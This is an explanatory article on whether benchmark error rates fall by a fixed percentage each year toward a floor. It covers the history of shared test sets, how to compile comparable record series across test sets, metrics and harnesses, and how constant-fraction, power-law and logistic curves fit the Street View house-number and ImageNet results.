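# How benchmark error rates change over the years, and whether they fall steadily toward a plateau

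## The claim that error falls by a fixed percentage each year

A benchmark is a fixed task with shared data and an agreed score, which researchers use to compare computer systems. *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* (Liberman, 2015) gives the Street View House Numbers dataset as an example. The task is to name the digit in each small image of a house number from Google Street View. The dataset has 73,257 labelled digits for training, another 531,131 for extra training, and a separate set of 26,032 for testing. The error rate is the share of test items that a system gets wrong, so a program that misreads 1,302 of the 26,032 digits has an error rate of 5%. Many fields instead report accuracy, which is one minus the error rate. Speech researchers use the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words actually spoken.

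When many groups use the same benchmark for years, the record series is the sequence of best results, each dated when someone first reached it. Suppose four systems come out in turn with error rates of 20%, 18%, 19% and 15%. The record series is 20, 18, 15, because the third system did not beat the record of 18%. A record series of error rates can only fall or stay flat, so it is little surprise when the best error on a benchmark comes down over ten years. The shape of the decline is more interesting, as is whether anyone could have used the early part to predict the rest.

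Liberman wrote that error rates "decline by a fixed percentage each year" and approach a limit that depends on the task and the quality of the data. Most of the decline comes from many small improvements. If this is right, a funder or a competitor could use a few years of results to estimate where a technology will stand several years later and where it will stop improving.

### How researchers came to share test sets

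Liberman traces the practice back to an attack on his own field by John Pierce, an influential Bell Labs executive who had supervised the team that built the first transistor and overseen the development of the first communications satellite. In 1966 Pierce chaired a committee that told the US National Academy of Sciences, in diplomatic terms, that machine translation was not very good. American funding for machine translation then fell to zero for more than twenty years. In 1969 Pierce criticized speech recognition more bluntly in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He wrote that people in that field behaved "like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", building elaborate systems that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and that nobody learned anything definite from the failures.

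DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tried again from 1972 to 1975 with a speech-understanding programme that relied on the artificial intelligence of the day. The programme came to be seen as a failure. According to Liberman, no American research money went to speech recognition or machine translation between 1975 and 1986.

Charles Wayne, on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, designed the programme that restored the funding. He needed something that a sponsor could defend against Pierce's complaints, so he chose the scoring method in advance and had an outside body, the US standards institute NIST, do the scoring. At the start of a project, the organisers published a detailed task definition and an evaluation plan, which they had worked out with the researchers. They also published NIST's scoring software, the training data and a development set on which the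 groups could test themselves. They withheld the evaluation data except during periodic public tests. After each test, every group had to explain its methods to the sponsor and the other groups.

This is the common task method. *50 Years of Data Science* (Donoho, 2017) calls it the Common Task Framework and reduces it to public training data, enrolled competitors, and a referee who automatically scores their entries against a hidden test set. Hiding the test set matters when studying error rates over time. A group that can see the answers may tune its system to those items, knowingly or not, which lowers the error without making the system better at the task.

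Accounts of the starting date differ. Liberman dates Wayne's idea to 1985. According to a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), DARPA has organised most of its speech and language research around common tasks since 1987. Both dates could be right if the evaluations took a couple of years to set up, but in some accounts Wayne joined DARPA only in 1988.

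Researchers at first disliked the repeated testing, and some compared it to being back in first grade and told exactly what to do. Sceptics of Pierce's school argued that measurement could not make an impossible task possible, such as turning water into gasoline. But the scoring software was public and automatic, and people who had objected to two tests a year soon "began testing themselves every hour". Some groups joined without any funding. Liberman reports that none of the 34 presentations at the first Conference on Applied Natural Language Processing in 1983 used a published data set or a formal metric, while all 274 at the 2010 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics used published data and published evaluation methods. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) recall that evaluation sections were unusual in papers in the early 1990s but normal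 ten years later.

### The rule and its sources

Liberman's 2015 slides come from a talk at the Cournot Centre in Paris, which published the text in its Prisme series in December 2017. After a long list of problems to which researchers had applied the common task method over thirty years, such as machine translation, speaker identification, parsing, information retrieval, summarisation, optical character recognition, and image and video analysis, he gives the rule about falling error rates as his first point under the heading "The general experience". He then adds that progress usually comes from many small improvements, that shared data turns out to have unexpected uses, and that the field has mostly avoided the "glamour and deceit" that Pierce complained about.

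The wording of the claim seems to go back to a talk at the Berlin 6 Open Access Conference, held in Düsseldorf on 11–13 November 2008 (idw, *Berlin 6 Open Access Conference*). It has changed little since 2015. Liberman (2018) used the same sentences for an audience in Beijing, in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*. They appear again in the University of Pennsylvania's class slides *Computational Linguistics and Human Language Technology* (2022), with "thirty years" updated to "thirty-five". The slides also explain that deep learning had by then replaced most of the methods behind the earlier results, but Liberman left the rule unchanged.

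Donoho repeats the rule as Liberman's summary, keeping three of the four items, and refers the reader to a lecture that Liberman gave at the Simons Foundation. Kenneth Church's tribute to Wayne, *Emerging trends*, repeats much of Liberman's account of why the common task method worked, including his remark that repeated rounds of training and testing are addictive. These accounts all come from Liberman, so finding the rule in several places does not make it well confirmed. Donoho adds no data on the rate of decline. He doesn't need any to argue that machine learning has succeeded essentially in those fields that applied the method systematically, because that argument requires only that error rates fell.

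Liberman never published a fit, and he gave no yearly percentage for any field or estimate of any limit, so "general experience" is a fair description of his claim. His comments on particular benchmarks are looser than the rule. He says that progress on the house numbers was unusually rapid, but that "steady progress almost always happens". His next example is a collection of telephone conversations on which progress had stalled about fifteen years earlier, at a word error rate of 20–30%. That stall is hard to reconcile with a fixed yearly percentage, unless it marked a limit that later moved.

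Selection is also a problem. Liberman says the method succeeded partly because funders could measure progress over time and so kept paying. A task on which error did not fall would probably have lost its funding, and few people would remember it thirty years later. An insider's general experience is therefore likely to lean toward the tasks that went well. This bias matters little in a talk meant to persuade other scientists to share their data, but it matters more to anyone who wants to forecast with the rule.

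### What a fixed percentage means

People easily confuse a fixed percentage with a fixed number of percentage points. If the best error rate on a benchmark falls from 40% to 30% in the first year, it has fallen by ten points and also by a quarter. In the second year, another drop of ten points would bring it to 20%, while another drop of a quarter would bring it to 22.5%.

| Year | Ten points lost each year | A quarter of the error lost each year | Points lost in the second case |
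|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | – |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 10 |
| 2 | 20% | 22.5% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 10% | 16.9% | 5.6 |
| 4 | 0% | 12.7% | 4.2 |

The series that falls by a fixed number of points each year reaches zero in year 4, while the series that falls by a fixed fraction halves about every 2.4 years and never reaches zero. Two results a year apart fit both patterns, and after two years the series still differ by only 2.5 points.

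Under Liberman's rule, each year's work removes the same share of the remaining error, so accuracy rises by less each year. Plotted as accuracy, the same series runs 60%, 70%, 77.5%, 83.1%, 87.3%, and a reader of that chart would probably say that progress is running out, even though the percentage reduction in error has not changed.

If some of the error can never be removed, as his limit implies, the whole error cannot fall by a fixed percentage every year, because it would eventually drop below the limit. The percentage more sensibly applies to the removable error, meaning the part above the limit, and "constant-fraction decline" has that meaning from here on. With a limit of 10%, a benchmark that starts at 40% error has 30 points of removable error. If a quarter of the removable error disappears each year, the measured error goes from 40% to 32.5%, 26.9% and 22.7%. The measured error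 therefore falls by 19%, then 17%, then 16%, although the removable error falls by the same percentage each year.

### Four claims in one rule

Liberman's sentences run together four claims that could be true or false separately:

1. The yearly fraction is constant.
2. There is a limit above zero.
3. The limit depends on the task and on the quality of the data.
4. Progress comes mostly from small gains.

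Record error can fall every year without the removable error shrinking by a constant fraction. If the removable error drops by 40% one year, 5% the next and 25% the year after, nobody could have forecast those drops from a fixed rate. Even a rate that held for decades might depend more on circumstances than on the tasks. Interactive AI Magazine, introducing a 2020 article by Liberman and Wayne, credits DARPA's success to "crisp, aggressive, and quantitative technical objectives" and strong multiyear funding as well as to the common task method. It also mentions growing data sets and rapidly increasing computing power. If money, data and computing power all grew steadily, they may have caused a steady decline in error, and there would be little reason to expect the decline to stay steady once any of them grew faster or slower.

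It is hard to establish whether error rates have a lower limit. A plateau in the record series is easy to see, but it may mean that the systems have reached the limit, that researchers have run out of ideas for a while, or that they have moved on to another benchmark. A series that is still falling steeply provides very little evidence of where it will stop, because a constant-fraction decline toward zero looks much the same in its early years as one toward 3%.

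Liberman does not say what he means by data quality. He could mean the training data, since a system that learns from poor examples will make more mistakes. He could also mean the answer key, and Church and Hestness give two good examples of problems with answer keys. In part-of-speech tagging, where the system marks each word as a noun, a verb and so on, human judges agree with one another about as often as systems agree with the judges. Once the remaining "errors" are the kind the judges themselves disagree about, the error rate cannot fall much further, or at least a further fall would mean little. Their second example is Visual Genome, a large collection of labelled pictures. One system's top answer matched the key about 50% of the time, but the key accepts only one label for each object, and the candidates for one object included "cap", "hat", "green hat" and "baseball cap". Church and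 Hestness believe the system was better than its score, and they seem to be right.

The floor is the error that would remain for a system that did the task perfectly, because some test items are wrong or ambiguous. This makes the claim about data quality testable, since correcting the answer key should lower the floor, and two test sets for the same task should have different floors if one has cleaner labels. The part of the limit that Liberman assigns to the task is vaguer. For instance, a recording may be too noisy for anyone to make out the words, and relabelling will not help.

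Liberman says that an improvement of 1% is a reason to break out the champagne, but he does not say whether he means one percentage point or one per cent of the error. At an error rate of 20%, the first would cut the error to 19% and the second to 19.8%. Ignoring the limit, a field making the smaller improvement each time would need about 29 of them to cut its error by a quarter in one year. That is plausible when many groups test themselves every hour and publish their methods. One could check the claim by measuring how much of the total fall in a series of record error rates came from its few largest steps.

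Improvements this small are also hard to distinguish from luck. On the house-number test set of 26,032 digits, a system with a 5% error rate that cuts its errors by 1% gets 13 more digits right. With a new test set of the same size, the number of mistakes would typically shift by about 35 through chance alone. Church and Hestness complain that leaderboards, the public rankings of systems by score, rarely include error bars.

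## Assembling a series of results that can be compared

Liberman published no fitted curve, so anyone who wants to test his rule must first collect the results. The steps, in order, are to choose a single test set, metric and evaluation harness, date each result, decide which results to plot, convert the scores to errors, and record the number of test items. The first step is harder than it looks because one benchmark name often refers to several different tests.

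### Fixing the test set, the metric and the harness

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles from 2019 in which the solver must use a few examples to infer a rule for transforming coloured grids. A program called icecuber won the first competition on it in 2020. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that now runs the benchmark, reports that icecuber solved about 20% of the private test set. The foundation's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that the same program solved 39% of a public set and 17% of a "semi-private" set, which the foundation keeps off the web but shows to commercial models during testing. The same program's error rate is therefore 61%, about 80% or 83%, depending on the set.

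Adjusting a score from one set to stand in for another is risky. ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, replaces the puzzles with small games whose controls and goals the player must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's paper describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones, while its testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a score of 13.3% on the public games for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose official score is 7.8%. This result fits the paper's description better than the policy's, but it covers only one model.

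The metric can change as well. For each level a model completes, ARC-AGI-3 divides a human player's number of moves by the model's and squares the result, so a model that takes 100 moves where the human took 10 earns 1%. In March 2026, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported, the human baseline was the second-best of ten players, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 0.37% to 0.25%. The April version of the paper uses the upper-median player among those who finished the level, and Opus 4.6 leads Gemini by 0.50% to 0.40%. The first entry in the record series therefore changed in both score and leading model within a month. The new baseline may not fully explain the change, because the April table lists Opus at its maximum setting. When a metric changes, someone has to recompute the old scores or start a new series.

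The harness is the software and rules for running a model on a test, including the model's tools, attempts and budget. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that ARC-AGI-3 does not specify whether the model should receive each game as an image, a grid of symbols, a summary of the objects, or a list of what changed since the last move. These choices can greatly affect scores. With a hand-built harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0.0% on another.

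### Dating each result

A model's release, its test and the publication of its score can be weeks apart. ARC Prize, for instance, may publish up to 30 days after a model comes out. The release date is best for studying what was technically possible, and the publication date is better for checking a forecast, because forecasters could not have known the score earlier. A series should use the same kind of date throughout. If a researcher runs a 2023 model on a new benchmark today, dating the result by release places it before the benchmark existed, while dating it by test makes the field look as if it had got worse.

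### Choosing which results to plot

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) plots every result as a dot and draws a line through the record-setting results. Its overview maps keep only the best result per task and month. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, prepares each data set in four ways in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). The first keeps only models that beat every earlier release. The second keeps the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaves out minor variants. The last two give every day a value, one by carrying the current record forward and the other by drawing a straight line from one record to the next.

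Suppose a large lab reports an error rate of 40% on day 0, a small lab reports 30% on day 100, and the large lab's next two main releases get 34% on day 200 and 20% on day 300.

| Points kept | Number of points | Error shown for day 200 | What the chart hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every result | 4 | 34% | How far the best system was ahead of the rest |
| Records only | 3 | – | The weaker system of day 200 |
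| Main releases of large labs | 3 | 34% | The small lab's record |
| Best so far, for each day | 301 | 30% | That only three measurements lie behind 301 values |
| Straight line between records, for each day | 301 | 25% | That the error fell in jumps |

A chart of every result also depends on how many weak or cheap systems people publish. A series of main releases can show results getting worse, which a series of records cannot, but somebody has to decide which variants are minor, and the choice of three companies leaves out everyone else. If a record stands for 200 days, the carried-forward series counts it 200 times. Epoch included the interpolated series because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. However, an interpolated value for day 200 can use a result from day 300, so nobody could have known it on day 200. Epoch's broad conclusion, that progress had sped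 up on three of its four measures, was the same for all four ways of preparing the data. Other studies should repeat this check, which takes little work once the data is in a spreadsheet.

Since a record series can only fall or stay flat, a lucky score stays in it. If eᵢ is the error of the system dated tᵢ, the record at time t is

R(t) = the smallest eᵢ with tᵢ ≤ t.

If the system with the lowest error rate does worse on a second test, its first score may have been lucky, but that score remains the record unless someone deletes it. If ten equally good systems each have an independent 20% chance of error on every item of a 500-item test, their measured error rates will scatter around 20% with a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. On average, the lowest of the ten will be about 17.2%, and that becomes the record. A new system then needs a true error rate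 almost three points below the others' to have an even chance of beating it. The record therefore falls even though no system has improved, and it may then stay flat while systems do improve. The effect is larger if labs publish only the best of many runs.

### Converting scores to errors

Sources can be inconsistent about whether a higher or lower score is better, so this is worth checking before converting a score. Ott and colleagues found 87 metrics that their source recorded as higher-is-better on some benchmarks and lower-is-better on others, and they had to sort these out by hand.

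Multiple-choice tests need a correction for guessing. With four options, a system that picks at random gets about 25% right, so an accuracy of 25% means zero skill. If g is the accuracy of random guessing,

skill = (accuracy − g) / (1 − g).

A system with an accuracy of 70% has a skill of (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60. Its corrected error is therefore 40%, which is also its raw error of 30% divided by 0.75.

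Correcting for guessing doesn't change the yearly percentage fall in Liberman's rule, because it divides every error on the test, including any floor, by the same number. For example, if the raw error halves from 60% to 30%, the corrected error halves from 80% to 40%. The correction does matter to anyone who fits a curve to accuracy, or who averages a four-option test with one that has no options. Epoch AI rescales each benchmark in its index of AI capabilities so that random guessing scores zero, and it also adjusts for known faulty items.

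The value of g is 25% when a test has four equally common answers. With two equally common answers it is 50%, as Ott and colleagues note, and it may be higher when one answer is more common than the others. If 90% of the film reviews in a test are positive, a program that always answers "positive" gets 90% right. The formula works only if a system either can answer a question or guesses blindly among all the options. A system that can always rule out two of four options and then guesses gets 50% right and has a computed skill of 33%.

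ARC-AGI-3 scores do not convert to an error rate. A model that completed every level but took twice as many moves as the human baseline would score 25%, even though it failed no levels. For ARC-AGI-3, "shortfall" is therefore a better word than "error" for 100% minus the score.

Each row should include the number of items along with the score, because that number determines the size of the chance variation. One game in ARC-AGI-3's semi-private set of 55 is worth 1.8 points, while one digit on the house-number test is worth 0.004 points. The number listed should be the one the scorer divided by. According to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, tasks that a model did not finish count as incorrect. If a model gets 40 of 500 items wrong and leaves another 20 unfinished, that rule gives an error rate of 12%, while dropping the unfinished items gives 8.3%.

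### One model, two scores on the same day

On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same semi-private games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. Each score is the best of six runs at different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
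|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what the model retains between moves. With the Standard harness, every company's model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. With the Provider Adapter, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning, and software condenses the conversation when it grows too long. OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness discarded this reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game afresh on every turn. When OpenAI changed those two settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

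The 62.7% can be plotted in a trend with the earlier official scores because they all come from the same kind of minimal interface. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the preceding records as 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, in July. From Opus 5 to Astra, the shortfall fell from 69.8% to 37.3%, a reduction of 47%. Using the 99.9%, which came from a harness, would give a reduction of 99.9% in about six weeks, and any curve through that point would be worthless. Many people did make this comparison. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with the 99.9%, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had compared this figure with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning the harness.

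Even the official series is not perfectly uniform. ARC Prize's policy limits each run to $10,000, but Astra's 62.7% score cost $26,098. If the foundation held earlier models to the limit, Astra had an advantage. Under the same policy, the foundation uses a single run rather than an average, so luck affects the scores. This may partly explain why Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. The Decoder article that gives 7.8% as the previous record also mentions about 20% for Anthropic's "Fable-class" models. Anyone compiling the series has to find out whether the 20% was an official score and what date it is from.

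OpenAI has a reasonable case for its own settings, because it uses them in its products and they are closer to what customers get. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepts general settings that any customer can turn on, but not a harness built for the benchmark. He sees "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, but thinks this is acceptable if they report settings and costs clearly. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both kinds of score. The adapter scores could become a second series, measuring models together with their makers' software, but it needs more data points. Sol's 38.3% cannot be the first, because it comes from the public games.

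There is also no conversion factor between the harnesses. The change of settings cut Sol's shortfall on the public games by 29%, from 86.7% to 61.7%, but Astra's shortfall on the semi-private games, at its max setting, fell by 96%, from 37.3% to 1.4%. The only safe way to join the two series is to rerun the older models on the new harness.

### Finding old scores

Many old scores come from the systems' developers. Of the 59 benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, Epoch runs 13 itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for 14, most of them older language tests. Developers choose their own settings and revise their figures. According to TNW, *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's Astra post and found that five numbers had changed after publication. One was Sol's score on a test of hacking skill, which rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. Anyone compiling scores should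 save a dated copy of each source page.

For research published before 2025, the obvious source was Papers With Code, a public site that linked papers to their code and ranked results by benchmark, but its coverage was patchy. Ott and colleagues took 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from it, and only 51% had results from three or more dates. To estimate what was missing, they picked 20 datasets at random, with 7,595 associated papers, and read 365 of these papers. Fourteen reported a new record, which implies about 291 record-setting papers across the 20 datasets. Papers With Code had 95 of them, or about a third. Because the estimate is based on only 14 papers, the true share could be anywhere from a fifth to a little over half. Missing records make progress look less steady than it was, because two or three small gains appear as one large one, and this makes Liberman's claim about small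 gains harder to check.

Papers With Code shut down in July 2025, though Coursera notes that its data is still public. Codesota, a site that hopes to replace it, reports in *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) that Meta closed it and that its address now leads to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* keeps the evaluation tables. The last snapshot is also on GitHub, but Codesota's *Papers with Code · API* (2026) says that nobody updates it. A member of Hugging Face's open-source team, who posts as nielz_r, is trying to revive the site. He uses AI agents to extract results from papers and checks them himself. So far he has covered only papers he already knew held records, so his collection can't yet be used to chart every result.

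### Checklist for someone else's trend chart

- Do all the points come from the same version of the same test set? "ARC-AGI-3" alone does not answer this.
- Has the scoring formula changed since the first point? If so, did anyone recompute the old scores?
- Which harness, reasoning setting and budget produced each score? Check the newest point first, because it has a large influence on where the curve goes next.
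- Do the dates refer to release, testing or publication, and is it the same for every point?
- Does the line show only records? If so, ask for the other results.
- Does the vertical axis show accuracy or error, and what would random guessing score?
- How many items does the test have? With 100 items and an error rate near 20%, luck alone typically moves a score by four points.
- Who measured each point, and can you download the data? If the source is a copy of Papers With Code, expect gaps before July 2025 and nothing after it.

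## Fitting a curve to the results

With a consistent series of results in hand, Liberman's rule becomes an equation with three unknown constants:

E(t) = F + (E₀ − F) × r^t

Here t is the time in years since the start of the series, E(t) is the error rate at that time, and E₀ is the error rate at t = 0. F is the floor, and r is the share of the removable error that remains after each year, so r lies between 0 and 1.

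Subtracting F from both sides leaves the removable error, E(t) − F = (E₀ − F) × r^t. A year later the right-hand side has one more factor of r, so the removable error falls by the fraction 1 − r every year. It halves after h years, where r^h = 1/2, and therefore

h = ln 2 / (−ln r).

In the earlier example, where a quarter of the error above the floor disappears each year, r is 0.75 and h is 2.4 years. The measured error falls each year by a fraction (1 − r) × (E − F) / E of its value, so when it is twice the floor, it falls at half the rate of the error above the floor.

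Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

ln(E − F) = ln(E₀ − F) + t × ln r

Anyone who knows F can therefore test the rule by plotting ln(E − F) against time and checking whether the points fall on a straight line. The points level off on the right if the chosen F is too low and bend downward if it is too high. ln(E − F) is also undefined for any result below F.

Psychologists use the same equation to describe how people improve with practice, and Clarke and Hunt (2025), in *Learn More From Your Data With Asymptotic Regression*, trace it to a 1951 paper by Stevens. They recommend estimating the starting value from the whole series, because the first measurement may be a poor guide. The same applies to E₀, which need not equal the first published result. Clarke and Hunt also warn that the method does not work on data that stay flat or change direction. A record series cannot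 change direction, but it can stay flat for years. The amount of data is a larger difference, because an experimenter can run as many trials as the participants will tolerate, while a benchmark may close after eight yearly results.

### Rival curves

Several other curves also fall quickly at first or level off at the end. They differ in how the fraction of the error lost per unit of time changes, so that fraction is the best way to compare them. In the table, λ is −ln r, A is the accuracy (1 − E), and the other letters are constants to be fitted.

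| Curve | Error at time t | Fraction of the error lost per unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant fraction, zero floor | E₀ × e^(−λt) | λ, the same at all times |
| Constant fraction, floor F | F + (E₀ − F) × e^(−λt) | λ(E − F)/E, shrinking to zero |
| Straight line | E₀ − bt | b/E, growing without limit |
| Power law | c × (t + s)^(−p) | p/(t + s), shrinking as time passes |
| Logistic | 1 / (1 + e^(k(t − m))) | kA, growing toward k |

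The straight line must eventually go below zero. Under the power law, the error stays positive, but each halving takes longer than the one before. The power law also depends on the date chosen as the field's start, since s is the age of the field at t = 0. If a researcher estimates s from the data, the power law becomes very flexible, and for large values of s it is almost the same as a constant-fraction decline.

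The logistic curve is the S-shaped one. Accuracy rises slowly from near zero, then quickly, then slowly toward 100%:

A(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

The constant m is the time at which accuracy reaches 50%, and k sets the speed. Differentiating gives dA/dt = kA(1 − A). Since the error E is 1 − A, it changes at the same speed in the opposite direction, so dE/dt = −kAE. Dividing by E gives

−(dE/dt) / E = kA.

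The fractional rate at which error falls is a constant, k, times the current accuracy. With k = 0.5 per year, error falls at a rate of 5% a year when accuracy is 10%, 25% a year when it is 50%, and 45% a year when it is 90%. The rate approaches 50% a year as accuracy nears 100%. The fractional rate therefore becomes nearly constant only late, and Liberman's rule describes the upper part of an S-curve. If the curve levels off at 1 − F instead of 100%, the same derivation shows that the removable error falls at a fractional rate of kA / (1 − F), where A is the current accuracy.

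The official ARC-AGI-3 scores from the previous section come from the lower part of such a curve. The best score rose from 0.5% to 7.8%, 30.2% and then 62.7%, so the new records cut the shortfall from 100% by 7%, 24% and 47%. A constant fraction would describe these cuts poorly, though four points are weak evidence and the records came at uneven intervals.

People also confuse falling error with exponentially rising accuracy. A 2026 blog post, *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, criticises four charts in which Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, drew exponential curves through rising benchmark scores. Such curves soon pass 100%, the highest possible score. On GDPval, which compares a model's work with that of human experts, Mollick's curve through five scores had a doubling time of 237 days and would have passed 100% about six weeks after the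 newest model came out. The post rightly argues that a logistic curve makes more sense.

The post also says that improvement is slowing, but that depends on whether we measure accuracy or error. On GDPval, it points out that the latest gain, of 12 points to 83%, was smaller than any earlier one. But that gain cut the shortfall from 100% from about 29 points to 17, a reduction of 41%. The logistic curve, like Liberman's rule, predicts smaller gains in accuracy near the top.

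### The street-number digits

Liberman's example uses two error rates on the house-number test, 36.7% in 2011 and 1.92% in 2015. With a floor of zero, r is (1.92 / 36.7)^(1/4), or 0.478, so the error fell by 52% a year and halved about every 11 months. With an assumed floor of 1%, r is (0.92 / 35.7)^(1/4), or 0.401, and the removable error fell by 60% a year.

Both curves pass exactly through both points, as would a curve with any other floor below 1.92%. But for 2016, the first predicts an error of 1.92% × 0.478 = 0.92%, and the second predicts 1% + 0.92% × 0.401 = 1.37%. The difference is about 117 digits out of 26,032, while chance typically changes a score at this level by about 17 digits. One more result could therefore separate the two predictions, provided that progress is as regular as the equation requires.

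However, the starting point of 36.7% was not the best result of 2011. According to Popular Science's *Vision Algorithm To Automatically Parse Addresses in Google Street View*, the Google and Stanford team that built the data set already had one system with 90% accuracy. *Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to House Numbers Digit Classification* later reported 94.85% accuracy, a 45.2% improvement in error. The previous best error rate must then have been 5.15% / (1 − 0.452), or 9.4%. Starting the record series at 9.4% changes the answer more than the floor does.

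| Error in 2011 | Assumed floor | Yearly fall in removable error | Prediction for 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36.7% | 0% | 52% | 0.92% |
| 36.7% | 1% | 60% | 1.37% |
| 9.4% | 0% | 33% | 1.29% |
| 9.4% | 1% | 42% | 1.53% |

The corrected series is also less regular than two endpoints suggest. At the end of 2013, Google's *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reported 97.84% accuracy on single digits, an error of 2.16%. The record error thus fell by 77% in about two years and then by only 11% in the next two. The slowdown could mean that the systems were close to a floor, perhaps well above 1%, or equally that most researchers had stopped working on the benchmark. Popular Science gives human accuracy as 98%, so the record had roughly reached the human error rate, although people can make careless mistakes on legible digits.

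### The ImageNet challenge

The ImageNet challenge, a yearly competition, provides a longer series. Programs had to name the object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. Each program could make five guesses per photo, and the top-5 error is the share of photos for which all five were wrong. ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017) announced that the 2017 competition would be the last, so the official series has eight points.

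The competition had separate rankings for entries that used outside training data, so the series below includes only results from the supplied data. In 2012, according to ImageNet (2012), the winning team had an error of 16.4% with the supplied data and 15.3% with extra data. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013) lists 11.7% and 11.2% for the 2013 winner. In 2015, however, the best error in ImageNet's outside-data table, 4.35%, was worse than the main winner's. The 2014 figure in the series is from ImageNet's table for that year. The figures for 2010, 2011 and 2015 are from He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), *Deep Residual Learning*, the slides of the team that won in 2015. Those for 2016 and 2017 are from the organisers' closing slides, Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*.

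| Year | Winner's top-5 error | Ratio to the previous year | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 0.91 | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 0.64 | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 0.72 | 28% |
| 2014 | 6.66% | 0.57 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 0.54 | 46% |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 0.84 | 16% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 0.75 | 25% |

The organisers' slides give the last two falls as 16.7% and 23.3% because the organisers calculated them from errors rounded to 3.6%, 3.0% and 2.3%. Rounding affects the calculated falls more as the errors get smaller.

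From 2010 to 2017 the error fell by an average of 30% a year, compounded, but the yearly falls ranged from 9% to 46%. The 2013 fall was the closest to the average. The 2012 fall came from one neural network. Without it, the record would not have fallen that year, because the next-best team's error of 26.2% was higher than the 2011 winner's. The fall from 2010 to 2011 is doubtful because the 2010 competition used a different set of photos.

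### Weighting the points

Fitting a curve requires deciding how much each miss should count. Ordinary least squares minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the results, in percentage points. A miss of one point counts the same at an error rate of 28% as at 2%, although in the second case the miss is half the error rate. The fit therefore depends mostly on the early years, when error rates are higher. Fitting the logarithm of the error rate instead makes misses of the same proportion count equally, so the later years have more influence.

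In principle the weights should reflect how noisy each result is. On a test with n items, chance gives the logarithm of the error a variance of about (1 − E) / (nE). A second source of scatter is the unevenness of research itself, which has nothing to do with the size of the test. If τ² is the variance from this second source, each point should have the weight

w = 1 / (τ² + (1 − E) / (nE)).

On ImageNet, with 100,000 test photos, the first source, sampling noise, hardly matters. It shifts the 2017 error by about 2% of its value, or 0.05 percentage points, while the winners typically lie 14% away from the best constant-fraction curve. The curve fits worst in 2015, when it gives 4.55% and the winner's error was 3.57%. That gap is about 17 times what chance would typically produce, so progress was faster than the curve for a while. Weighting these points by sampling noise alone would give very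 narrow but meaningless intervals.

On a small test, the chance term dominates. With 100 items and an error rate of 5%, the standard error from chance is about 44% of that rate, so an unweighted log fit would give far too much influence to the latest results. But those results also provide most of the information about a floor.

### How well the data separate the curves

The next table shows each curve fitted twice, once in percentage points and once in logarithms. The typical miss is the square root of the average squared miss. The power law counts years from 2009. The 2018 predictions come from the log fits, except for the straight line, which has no usable log fit here because it goes below zero.

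| Curve | Constants fitted | Typical miss in points | Typical miss as a share of the error | Prediction for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 2.8 | – | −6.0% |
| Power law | 2 | 4.0 | 34% | 2.6% |
| Constant fraction, zero floor | 2 | 1.9 | 14% | 1.4% |
| Constant fraction, fitted floor | 3 | 1.9 | 14% | 1.5% |
| Logistic | 2 | 1.6 | 13% | 1.3% |

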